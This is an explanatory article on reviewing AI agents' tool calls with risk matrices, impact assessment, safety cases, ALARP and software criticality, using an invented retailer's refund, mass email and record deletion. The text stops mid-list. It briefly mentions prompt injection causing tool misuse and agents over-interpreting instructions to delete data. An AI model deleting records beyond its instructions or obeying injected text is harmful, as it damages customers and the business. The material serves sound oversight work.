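# Safety cases and impact assessments for AI agents: reviewing actions by their consequences

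## The three kinds of review and the example used throughout

Risk management, impact assessment and the safety case are methods for deciding whether an activity is acceptable, and how closely to examine it, before it goes ahead. All three follow the principle that the depth of the examination should depend on what could happen if the activity went wrong. Organisations in energy, transport and defence have worked this way for decades. Companies now let AI agents issue refunds, send messages and alter databases, often with no person checking each step, and they have to decide which steps to review more closely.

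### Agents, tool calls and actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. By itself the model can only generate text, so developers connect it to tools that let it act. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists editing files, querying databases and controlling devices among the actions these tools make possible.

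A tool call is one request from the agent to a tool: send this email, run this database command. It is the smallest unit of action that a reviewer can stop or let through. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting agents' tool calls, defines an action as a record with seven parts:

$$a = (\tau, \kappa, \delta, \pi, \rho, \sigma, \theta)$$

Here τ is the type of action (one of eleven categories, such as file deletion, database query and network request), κ is the name of the tool, δ is a description in ordinary language, π is the parameters, ρ is the raw payload, such as the exact text of a command, σ is an optional session identifier and θ is the time. No field records the consequence, so a person or another program has to work it out. A command that deletes one test record and a command that deletes every customer can have the same type and tool, and differ only by a short condition at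 the end of the payload.

Reviewing actions therefore differs from reviewing outputs. An output reviewer reads what a model has written and judges whether it is true, lawful or offensive, and whoever receives a bad answer can still ignore it, whereas an action reviewer has to work out what a call will change in the world. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this distinction in its taxonomy of faults. It lists confident factual errors and toxic text under output quality. Tool misuse has a separate heading, which includes calls triggered by prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) and loops of calls that run up costs. The categories can overlap, since a factual error can cascade through a plan of several steps. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that two records belong to the same person and then delete one of them.

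Checking that a call is well formed doesn't help much either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that two valid calls can differ substantially in risk. It tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, could predict the risk before the call went out. On 987 test cases from the model GPT-OSS, the probe correctly identified 818 low-risk calls and only 24 medium-risk ones, partly because low-risk calls made up most of the data. These proportions come from a research dataset, so they are weak evidence about any real business. They do illustrate that the calls worth stopping may be few and hard to tell from the rest.

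A reviewer also cannot judge an agent's risk by studying the model alone. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, states that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but the available tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action. The study separates perception tools, which take information in, from action tools, which change something, and it treats a shift towards action tools as adding risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue for auditors, gives the example of an agent with deletion access that over-interprets an instruction, a failure with no equivalent in a system that only makes predictions.

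### An invented retailer

Consider an online retailer whose support agent answers customers, issues refunds, sends email and maintains the customer database. The retailer is invented, and so are its numbers. Its agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day. If a member of staff spent one minute on each, the checking would take more than 33 hours a day, so the retailer has to choose. Three of the agent's actions will serve as test cases:

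- Action A: the agent refunds $80 to one customer.
- Action B: the agent sends an email to 40,000 customers.
- Action C: the agent deletes 40,000 customer records that it has judged to be duplicates. A backup copies the database every night.

Each of them is something a support department might quite reasonably want done.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from two documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. ISO alone wrote *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, for organisations of any sort. The two documents differ in places, and the differences matter for agents.

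Guide 51 defines a *hazard* as a "potential source of harm". OPSS, the British government's product-safety office, reads this broad definition as covering processes and premises as well as products and substances. For software, it helps to define a hazard more specifically as a state of the system that can lead to harm. At the retailer, one hazard is that the agent has permission to delete customer records and also treats two people with the same name and address as one. This is a hazard even though it hasn't caused any harm yet. Khoo and colleagues instead use "hazard" for the impact that follows a failure, such as a data breach, which most safety engineers would call the harm.

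A *consequence* is what an action or failure changes in the world, including for people outside the organisation. This is broader than either standard. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event "affecting objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation managing the risk. A retailer may include its customers' welfare among its objectives, but the definition doesn't require it to. ISO/IEC define harm only in terms of people's health, property and the environment. A customer whose order history is lost has suffered a consequence, but the loss is hard to classify as damage to property.

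*Severity* is how bad a consequence is. It is easy to confuse with permanence, but distinguishing the two lets a reviewer ask about each. A six-hour failure of a hospital's records system may be severe for the patients who had to wait, even if the hospital later restores the system completely. A misspelt name in a message to a colleague is permanent once sent but hardly matters.

*Likelihood* is the chance of something happening, and an estimate of it should specify what that something is. ISO allows people to measure likelihood or judge it, and to state it in words or as a number. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For Action C, these correspond roughly to how often the agent works on the customer database, how often it mistakes two customers for one, and whether anybody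 notices in time to correct the mistake. A developer who reports that the agent misidentifies one duplicate in a thousand has given only the second of these figures.

Safety engineers use *risk* to mean the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000 defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes outcomes that are better than expected. The broader definition suits a company deciding whether to enter a new market, but the narrower one is more useful for the deletion of customer records.

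A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents a harmful action or limits its consequences. ISO calls it a control and notes that controls may not always have their intended effect. ISO/IEC rank safeguards in order of priority: first a design that removes the hazard, then guards and protective devices, and last information for the user. They use this order because even well-designed guards can fail or be violated, and people may not follow instructions. For the retailer, this would mean first giving the agent no deletion tool at all, then capping the number of records that one call can delete, and last writing a rule telling the agent to be careful. The comparison is loose because an agent is not really the "end user" that ISO/IEC had in mind, but a written rule, like a printed warning, works only if the reader follows it.

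*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In Action C, the nightly backup is a safeguard, and the risk to any changes customers made after the last backup is part of the residual risk. Khoo and colleagues expect the residual risk of agents to be significant. They mention that prompt injection filters trained on old attacks may miss new ones, and that some risks arise only when two capabilities interact.

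### Three methods, three questions

ISO 31000 arranges risk management as a cycle. An organisation establishes the context, including its criteria for how much risk it will take. It identifies risks and records them in what eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *ISO 31000:2018* calls a risk register. It analyses each risk by considering consequences and likelihood, evaluates the results against its criteria, and treats the risks that need treatment. It monitors and consults throughout, and can return to any earlier step when it learns something new. The text is guidance, and ISO states that it cannot be used for certification. The third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is a committee draft and will replace the 2018 text.

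Risk managers decide which risks to treat, and so where to direct effort. For Action C, the retailer's risk manager would enter "agent deletes records that are not duplicates" in the register, compare it with the other entries, and perhaps decide to pay for a cap on deletions.

An impact assessment is a documented study that an organisation makes before a decision to establish who will be affected and what duties follow. A short screening step often comes first, to decide how detailed the study needs to be. For Action C, the assessor would start with the people behind the 40,000 records and ask what each group stands to lose and what the retailer owes them, perhaps notice or a way to have a mistake corrected. Risk management under ISO 31000 also takes these people into account, since the standard counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder and calls for stakeholders to be involved.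 But unlike an impact assessment, it considers their interests through the organisation's objectives, so a retailer could treat every risk in its register to its own satisfaction and still not know whom it had harmed.

A reviewer of a safety case checks whether its argument for acceptable safety holds. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough when people use it in a stated setting. Test results alone, or a list of good practices that the developer followed, do not make a safety case, because the reader has to supply the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The retailer would have to claim, for example, that its agent can remove duplicate records without unacceptable harm to customers, and explain why its tests and its backup support that claim. A reviewer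 would then look for flaws in that explanation.

Safety cases are also easy to confuse with the *safety frameworks* that AI developers publish. According to Buhl and colleagues, a framework is a company's policy for all its most advanced systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer that showed it had fully followed its framework would still need to argue that doing so makes the system safe enough.

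### What exactly is under review

People who say that they have "reviewed the agent" may mean quite different things. The retailer could review any of four units.

| Unit | At the retailer | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent as built: model, instructions, tools, memory | Should we build or buy it? |
| Deployment | The agent at work on live customer accounts, with particular permissions | Should we switch it on here? |
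| Change | A new model version, or a newly added deletion tool | Does the earlier approval still stand? |
| Single action | The deletion of these 40,000 records | Should this call go ahead? |

Risk management in the ISO 31000 form belongs to none of these rows in particular. ISO wrote the guidance for the organisation as a whole, and says that it can apply to any activity and to decisions at all levels. Engineers have a more specific version. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard MIL-STD-882E, takes the system as its unit and follows it from design through testing and use to disposal. (AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, lists an amended issue from September 2023.)

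The unit of review in a safety case is also the system, but the claim specifies the deployment, because "safe enough" means little without saying where and for whom. Buhl and colleagues say safety cases usually inform large "go/no go" decisions, such as whether to build, deploy, procure or license a system. Impact assessment fits the deployment best, because the same agent affects different people in a shoe shop and in a hospital, and an assessor cannot name them until someone has proposed a use.

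The engineering standard MIL-STD-882E has a separate task for reviewing proposed engineering changes, along with deficiency reports and mishaps. Changes to agents may deserve more attention than they seem to, because a developer can quickly add a tool that lets an agent erase customer records it could previously only read.

The three methods were all designed for decisions that a committee has weeks or months to consider, but the retailer's agent makes 2,000 calls a day. Researchers have begun to build methods for assessing single actions. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the risk of what agents do, defines the action as the "atomic unit" of behaviour and the basis for assessment, and it scores each action together with its context. Khoo and colleagues show why context matters in a worked example about an imaginary coding agent that might delete database tables. They rate the impact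 at 3 out of 5, partly because the agent's apps only ever reach a staging environment, a copy used for testing. Deleting the same tables from a live shop would be more serious, even if the tool call were identical, so a reviewer of single actions still needs to know where the agent is deployed.

Khoo and colleagues argue against writing separate controls for every tool. Many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things, so they expect such controls to be too granular and to soon become obsolete, inconsistent and overly restrictive. They prefer to group risks by capability, such as executing code or making business transactions. This is a good objection to separate rules for each tool, but a weaker one to examining individual calls, because capabilities are too broad to separate the cases that matter. For example, "file and data management" covers both correcting one customer's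 postcode and deleting 40,000 records.

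## Severity, likelihood and tolerable risk

Risk managers usually compare actions with a risk score, which combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. The score gives a reviewer grounds to treat the correction of one postcode differently from the deletion of 40,000 records. Many risk managers read the score from a *risk matrix*, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, where each cell has a rating such as High or Low.

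### How the US military standard builds a score

The military standard MIL-STD-882E is a convenient example because it states all its thresholds. An assessor identifies what *mishap* a hazard could lead to, then assigns the mishap to one of four severity categories. A mishap is the Department of Defense's term for an event that unintentionally kills or injures people, makes them ill through their work, or damages property or the environment. Meeting any one of a category's criteria is enough, so an accident that hurts nobody but costs $10 million is Catastrophic.

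| Category | Injury or illness | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
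| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The words "reversible" and "irreversible" appear only in the environmental criterion. The term "permanent" disability is similar, but the monetary criterion has no equivalent. A loss of $2 million is Critical whether or not the owner later recovers it, so a reviewer who cares about reversibility has to record it separately.

The assessor also chooses a probability level, which together with the severity level determines the rating. The Department prefers real data on how often the mishap happens and uses verbal descriptions when there are none. An appendix gives example numbers as guidance, but each program has to document the numbers it uses.

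| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Example probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | Will happen several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | Likely to happen sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
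| Remote | Unlikely but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it won't happen | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Under the standard, no amount of training or warning can move a mishap to this level. If the retailer removed its agent's deletion tool, the hazard of the agent deleting something by mistake would count as Eliminated, but telling the agent never to delete anything would not be enough.

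The rating also affects who has to agree to the risk. Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known risk, the official specified in a separate Department instruction must accept it. For a Serious or High risk, a user representative at an equivalent level must formally concur first. An assessor who picks the wrong cell can therefore send the decision to the wrong people.

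The first two editions of this standard had no matrix, and the third included a qualitative one in an appendix, according to a history presented at the NDIA, an American defence industry association. Today a program must use the standard's printed tables unless its part of the Department has approved tailored ones. The future of these tables is uncertain because the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group has a charter to consider revising the standard, adopting a non-government one or cancelling it.

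### Scoring the refund, the email and the deletion

To score the retailer's three actions, someone has to specify a mishap for each and estimate its cost and its chance. Suppose the retailer settles on these:

- Action A: the agent refunds $80 to a customer who isn't owed it. This happens in 1 refund out of 50.
- Action B: the email exposes customers' home addresses to one another, and the retailer sends each of the 40,000 recipients a $1.50 voucher as an apology. The chance is 1 in 200.
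- Action C: the agent's rule for spotting duplicates is badly wrong, and staff spend $30,000 worth of time restoring the records from the backup. The chance is 1 in 500.

The last column below multiplies the loss by its probability, which gives the *expected loss*, the average cost per action over a long run.

| Action | Loss | Severity | Probability level | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
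| A: refund | $80 | Negligible | Probable | Medium | $1.60 |
| B: email | $60,000 | Negligible | Occasional | Low | $300 |
| C: deletion | $30,000 | Negligible | Occasional | Low | $60 |

The matrix ranks the $80 refund as the most serious of the three. All the losses fall below $100,000, so they get the same severity rating and differ only in probability.

Part of the problem is that the Department chose the thresholds for weapons. The retailer could divide every money threshold by 1,000, making a loss of $10,000 or more Catastrophic. The email and the deletion would then both be High, and the refund would stay Medium. That order is much more sensible, but the email and the deletion would still share a rating even though one has five times the expected loss of the other. A mistake that bankrupted the company would also be in the same severity category as both.

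Monetary loss also leaves out much of what matters in these two actions. The Department's definition covers repairs, clean-up, injuries, environmental liabilities and any known fines, but it doesn't mention data. A $500,000 fine for exposing the addresses would raise the email's severity to Marginal under the original thresholds, but the customers' distress would not change the rating.

### Cox's criticisms

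The best-known critique of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices but repeats Cox's main complaints and accepts that matrices have many limitations.

One complaint about risk matrices is that their resolution is coarse. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and Talbot quotes his figure of less than 10%. The bands are too wide. In the military example, Remote covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so two mishaps in the same cell can differ a thousandfold in probability, apart from any difference in severity.

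A more damaging complaint is that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's proof, which uses a grid with only two rows and two columns. A hazard that is high on both scales gets a high rating, one that is low on both gets a low rating, and a mixture gets medium. Cox then supposed that severe events are rarer, in this exact way:

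$$\text{frequency} = z - \text{severity}, \qquad \text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times \text{severity}$$

Suppose each hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and any value above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. Both are low, so its rating is low, and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so its rating is medium, but its risk is only 0.065. In this example, every hazard rated low has a risk of 0.125 or more, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125. A manager who used this matrix to pick the worse of a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard would always be wrong, and would do better by choosing at random.

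The proof depends on a negative correlation between severity and likelihood. The blog Eight to Late (2009) observes that such correlations are quite common. Vatanpour and colleagues suggest this is because organisations have already worked to make their worst accidents rare. The retailer's numbers have the same general pattern, with frequent small mistakes in refunds and rare large ones in emails and deletions.

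Its refund and email also show a reversed ranking. Under the original thresholds, the refund is rated Medium with an expected loss of 0.02 × $80 = $1.60, while the email is rated Low with an expected loss of 0.005 × $60,000 = $300. The email is worse both in its single loss and on average, so this ranking can't be defended by arguing that large losses deserve extra weight because one big loss can ruin a company that could absorb many small ones.

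Tailoring the thresholds would fix this pair, but the ratings could still place a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose the retailer used the smaller thresholds and added safeguards that cut the chance of the bad deletion to 1 in 500,000. The deletion would be Catastrophic and Remote, and therefore Serious, with an expected loss of 6 cents. A mistaken $900 refund on a laptop, with a chance of 9 in 1,000, would be Marginal and Occasional, and therefore only Medium, with an expected loss of $8.10. A cautious retailer might want this order, but it should then state how much extra weight it gives to large losses rather than let the width of the Remote band set that weight arbitrarily.

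Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example that Cox and his co-authors took from an earlier edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably be rated Frequent, and the larger spill gets the higher risk rating because each one is more severe, even though the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The top probability level has no upper limit, so it covers both weekly events and events that happen several times an hour. This matters for software that repeats an action thousands of times.

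Cox also objects that the inputs are ambiguous, so two careful people can put the same hazard in different cells. Suppose the retailer sends its email every week. The chance of a mishap is 1 in 200 per email, which is Occasional, but about 23% per year, which is Frequent. Counting per year instead of per email raises the rating from Low to Medium. The deletion has a similar problem. If the agent wrongly identifies one duplicate in 1,000, each run will delete about 40 real customers. An assessor would score this small, nearly certain mishap as Negligible and Frequent, for a rating of Medium, which is higher than the Low given to the rare failure of the whole rule.

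Krisper finds the same trouble in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety. Its guidance on how often drivers meet a dangerous situation has one level for "a few times a year" and another for once a month or more, so it isn't clear where six times a year belongs. Krisper adds that a borderline choice can lower a component's safety grade by one step and halve the development effort. This gives the people who would pay for the extra work a reason to prefer the lower level.

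Krisper lists 24 problems and would abandon matrices altogether. One problem is multiplying scores, such as an impact of 3 by a likelihood of 2. These numbers only put things in order, like places in a race, so their product has no clear meaning. The military matrix avoids this fault because the assessor looks up a pair of scores instead of multiplying them. Krisper would have assessors estimate ranges for probability and loss, run many simulated cases, and plot how likely the total loss is to exceed each amount. The retailer could do this for refunds, where it has thousands of examples, but it would be much harder for a deletion that has never gone wrong.

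### The defence, and what experiments have found

Talbot replies that the faults Cox finds are those of badly designed matrices. He objects that the only consequence table in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper largely lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. He thinks a matrix can be very effective in a workshop where people need a timely result. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, makes a similarly modest claim, presenting the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first.

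Talbot is right that good design can limit a matrix's errors, but Cox's basic point that neighbouring ratings can be wrong still holds. Suppose each band on both scales is exactly ten times the one below, and the ratings follow the diagonals of the grid. Two hazards with neighbouring ratings can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their risks differ by less than a factor of ten, and a hazard rated two steps higher is always the larger risk. The military matrix has no such guarantee, because its Remote band spans a factor of a thousand and it uses only four ratings.

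Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They rated the infections using severity and frequency criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition for Cox's worst case, but the ratings were still in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the highest risk among the low-rated infections was 3. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium but had smaller risks than a real virus rated low.

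This is one small dataset, and the researchers assigned the severity numbers themselves. It suggests that reversals are possible in realistic conditions but not routine. The researchers conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. They mention a fix from drinking-water planning in Alberta, where planners score frequency and consequence numerically and base the rating on the product.

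Even a correct matrix only helps if people can read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short paragraph of text. On 18 questions, readers of a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and readers of the text averaged 7.21, which was not a significant difference. In the second, each level of the matrix stood for a value five times larger than the one before. Participants who saw the levels numbered 1 to 5 scored 7.61 on average, while those who saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.39.

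That is a large gain from an easy change, though even the better group got more than 40% of the answers wrong. Professional risk managers might do better than the public, but they may also be more prone to a different bias. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre found that coloured cells bias people towards changes that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A team at the retailer might, for example, spend its budget moving one risk from yellow to green when the same money would have reduced a red risk by more without changing its colour.

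### How much risk is tolerable

A rating ranks risks, but someone still has to decide which ones to accept. The American standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. British law requires whoever creates a risk at work to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that doesn't depend on one official's willingness.

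The regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, and its principles quote the courts on what this means. In one judgment that HSE quotes, the owner of a workplace must put the amount of risk on one side of a scale, and on the other the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a safeguard only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. As a formula, the owner must adopt a safeguard unless

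$$\frac{\text{cost of the safeguard}}{\text{value of the harm it prevents}} > d$$

where d is some number well above 1. In an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, d would be exactly 1. Guidance from HSE (2025) insists that the disproportion must always be gross but doesn't define the word. It suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances.

Suppose the retailer's agent runs a clean-up like Action C once a month for five years, at an expected loss of $60 each time, or $3,600 in total. A program that would catch every faulty list of duplicates costs $5,000. The retailer wouldn't buy it on an ordinary comparison, since it costs about 1.4 times what it saves. The British test comes from health and safety law, so it is only an analogy here, but it would require the retailer to buy the program, because hardly anyone would call 1.4 a gross disproportion. The test deliberately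 favours the people at risk, which seems reasonable when they don't benefit from the money saved.

A safeguard can also create new risks. Under HSE's guidance on hazardous sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, if a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk to them counts against its benefits. If the retailer kept copies of every deleted record for a year, it would protect customers whose records the agent deleted by mistake, but it would expose former customers who had asked for their data to be erased.

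Engineers usually define three regions of risk, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first drew these regions for nuclear power stations and later extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

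The limits are annual chances of death for one person. The consultancy Risktec gives the upper limit as 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and counts anything below 1 in a million as insignificant. The workers' limit is quite high. Risktec calculates that someone would reach it by making 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year. Few modern sites with active safety programs come near it, and companies often design new sites for a risk of between 1 and 3 in 10,000. Nearly all industrial risks therefore fall in the middle region, where whether a risk is tolerable depends mostly on the argument about gross disproportion.

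### A limit for lost data and disclosure

HSE's general approach would allow a similar numerical limit for an agent that deletes records or exposes addresses. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* uses asthma and non-fatal injuries as well as deaths to illustrate risk, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three regions to all risks, whether or not anyone can quantify them. But the existing numbers don't transfer easily. The document on nuclear risk available from ONR, the nuclear regulator, warns that precisely the same limits do not apply to every industrial risk.

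Scaling the limit on the risk of death by severity doesn't work either. Suppose people judged the permanent loss of an account history to be one ten-thousandth as bad as death. Multiplying the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year by 10,000 gives a probability of 1, so the retailer could destroy every customer's history every year and stay within the limit, which nobody would accept.

Another approach is to convert everything to money. The Ministry of Defence guidance allows a single matrix for injury, environmental damage, financial loss and harm to reputation, if assessors can express them all in common terms. The difficulty is deciding whose losses to count. A retailer can easily add up the cost of its own vouchers and staff time, but it is much harder to estimate what a lost history costs the customer, and the retailer has little reason to try.

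Comparison with existing practice seems more promising, and it follows HSE's advice on gross disproportion. If staff who clean the database by hand wrongly delete 1 record in 2,000, the retailer could treat that rate as the upper limit. An agent that wrongly deletes 1 in 1,000 would exceed that limit, deleting the records of about 40 real customers in Action C where staff would have deleted 20. The limit is only as good as the existing practice, and it ignores speed. A person working through 40,000 records by hand might notice the problem after the first few, but the agent deletes them all at once.

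For that reason, a limit on the risk to each person isn't enough. HSE also asks for *societal risk* to be considered, which for the retailer would mean the chance of many customers losing their records at once. A customer's annual chance of losing a record could be the same whether the agent makes scattered mistakes all year or causes one disaster that overwhelms the staff who would have to repair it, so the retailer would need a separate limit for such a disaster.

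A further difficulty with disclosure is that the harm varies enormously between people. The $1.50 voucher is the same for all 40,000 recipients of the email. HSE instead assesses individual risk for a hypothetical person at greatest risk, who here might be a customer who has moved house to escape a violent partner. The weekly email has about a 23% chance of exposing her address within a year. If 1 in 1,000 such exposures led to her death, her annual risk would be about 2.3 in 10,000, more than twice the limit for the public. Some disclosures therefore need no new limit, because the existing limit for deaths applies.

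That calculation is weak because the retailer has no good way to estimate the 1 in 1,000. It would have similar trouble estimating the chance that its agent exposes the addresses in the first place. The Department of Defense faces the same problem with software, and it leaves out the likelihood of failure when it first grades how critical a software function is.

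## Setting the depth of review when likelihood is unknown

When nobody can estimate how often a system will fail, a reviewer can still assess how bad a failure would be and whether anything could stop it in time. Engineers combine these two assessments into a grade called *criticality*, which determines how much evidence a developer must produce before the engineers accept the system.

Risk and criticality are easy to confuse because both depend on severity, but criticality leaves the probability out:

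$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}, \qquad \text{criticality} = f(\text{severity}, \text{degree of control})$$

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 10,000 sets of records and finds no bad deletions. The retailer's estimate of the risk falls, but the deletion's criticality stays the same because the tests haven't changed what the agent could delete or who could stop it. Only a design change, such as removing the agent's access to part of the database, can lower the criticality.

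### How the military standard grades software

MIL-STD-882E has a separate procedure for software because, the Department of Defense explains, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. Engineers can measure how quickly identical valves wear out, but a faulty line of code typically fails whenever certain conditions arise, so its past failure rate depends on how often those conditions occurred.

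The Department replaces probability with the *software control category*, which describes how much authority software has over dangerous equipment and whether anything else can intervene. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls this a unique feature of the standard. The last column of the table below adds a rough equivalent for the retailer's agent.

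| Category | What the software does | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the equipment, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene to prevent the mishap | Runs a deletion that takes effect at once |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Schedules a deletion that a separate program can cancel within the hour |
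| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition | Proposes a deletion, which a person carries out after independent checks |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap | Reports how many duplicates the database seems to contain |
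| 5. No safety impact | Has no authority over the equipment and supplies no safety information | Drafts a greeting for a staff newsletter |

Scales of autonomy for AI agents look similar. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics for agents, reproduces a three-degree scale from the OECD: a person approves each action, a person can step in to stop the agent, or no person is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels named after the user's role, from operator to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts those five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels.

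Unlike the OECD's groups, the military categories depend on whether an intervention would come in time. Suppose an employee can stop the agent but needs ten minutes to notice a deletion that takes two seconds. The agent would be in the OECD's middle group, but the Department would count it as autonomous.

The assessor then combines the control category with the severity category from the ordinary risk matrix to get a *software criticality index*, where 1 is the most demanding level.

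| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum *level of rigor*. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety-specific testing and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

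The Department points out this table "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like one. But if a developer skips the required work, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 or Low for index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so someone can accept the risk as it stands.

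*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) criticizes the standard for confusing two technical meanings of risk, one of which concerns only the loss of computer control. The criticism has some basis, because High in the risk matrix means that a mishap is both severe and fairly likely, but here it can mean that nobody has finished the analysis. A manager who sees both in the same register could easily confuse them.

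### The deletion, carried out and only proposed

Under the Department's thresholds, the $30,000 repair bill for Action C is Negligible. Categories 1 to 4 then all lead to index 4, so the retailer would need the same tests whether its agent deleted the records or only suggested deleting them. The retailer's own thresholds, which are a thousand times smaller, are more informative because they make any loss of $10,000 or more Catastrophic.

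Suppose first that the agent carries out the deletion alone. It takes effect at once and nobody can prevent it, so the software belongs in category 1. The nightly backup doesn't change this, because staff use it to repair the damage afterwards, and the $30,000 is already the cost of that repair. Category 1 combined with Catastrophic severity gives index 1.

The retailer would struggle to meet that standard. Its engineers can read the program that connects the model to the database, but they can't check the billions of numbers inside a large language model the way they check code. Under the Department's rule, the unfinished analysis would count as a High risk.

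If the agent instead only proposes a list, and a member of staff deletes the records, the agent falls under category 3, which gives index 2. The retailer would then no longer have to analyse the code, which it couldn't do. Category 4 would give index 3, but it covers "safety-related" information, a term that the standard elsewhere reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. Information for more serious decisions appears under category 3.

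Category 3 also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. An employee who sees only the agent's list cannot independently tell that two customers with the same name and address are different people. The retailer would need further checks, such as a separate program that compares their purchase histories. Without these checks, a cautious assessor would choose category 2, and the proposal would return to index 1, where it was when the agent acted alone.

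### Exposure and controllability in cars

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard has little detail on which mitigations suit which level of risk, and turns to the car industry's standard for help. ISO 26262 also avoids estimating how often software fails, but it keeps some information about likelihood. An assessor scores each hazard on three scales:

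- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly a crash could injure people.
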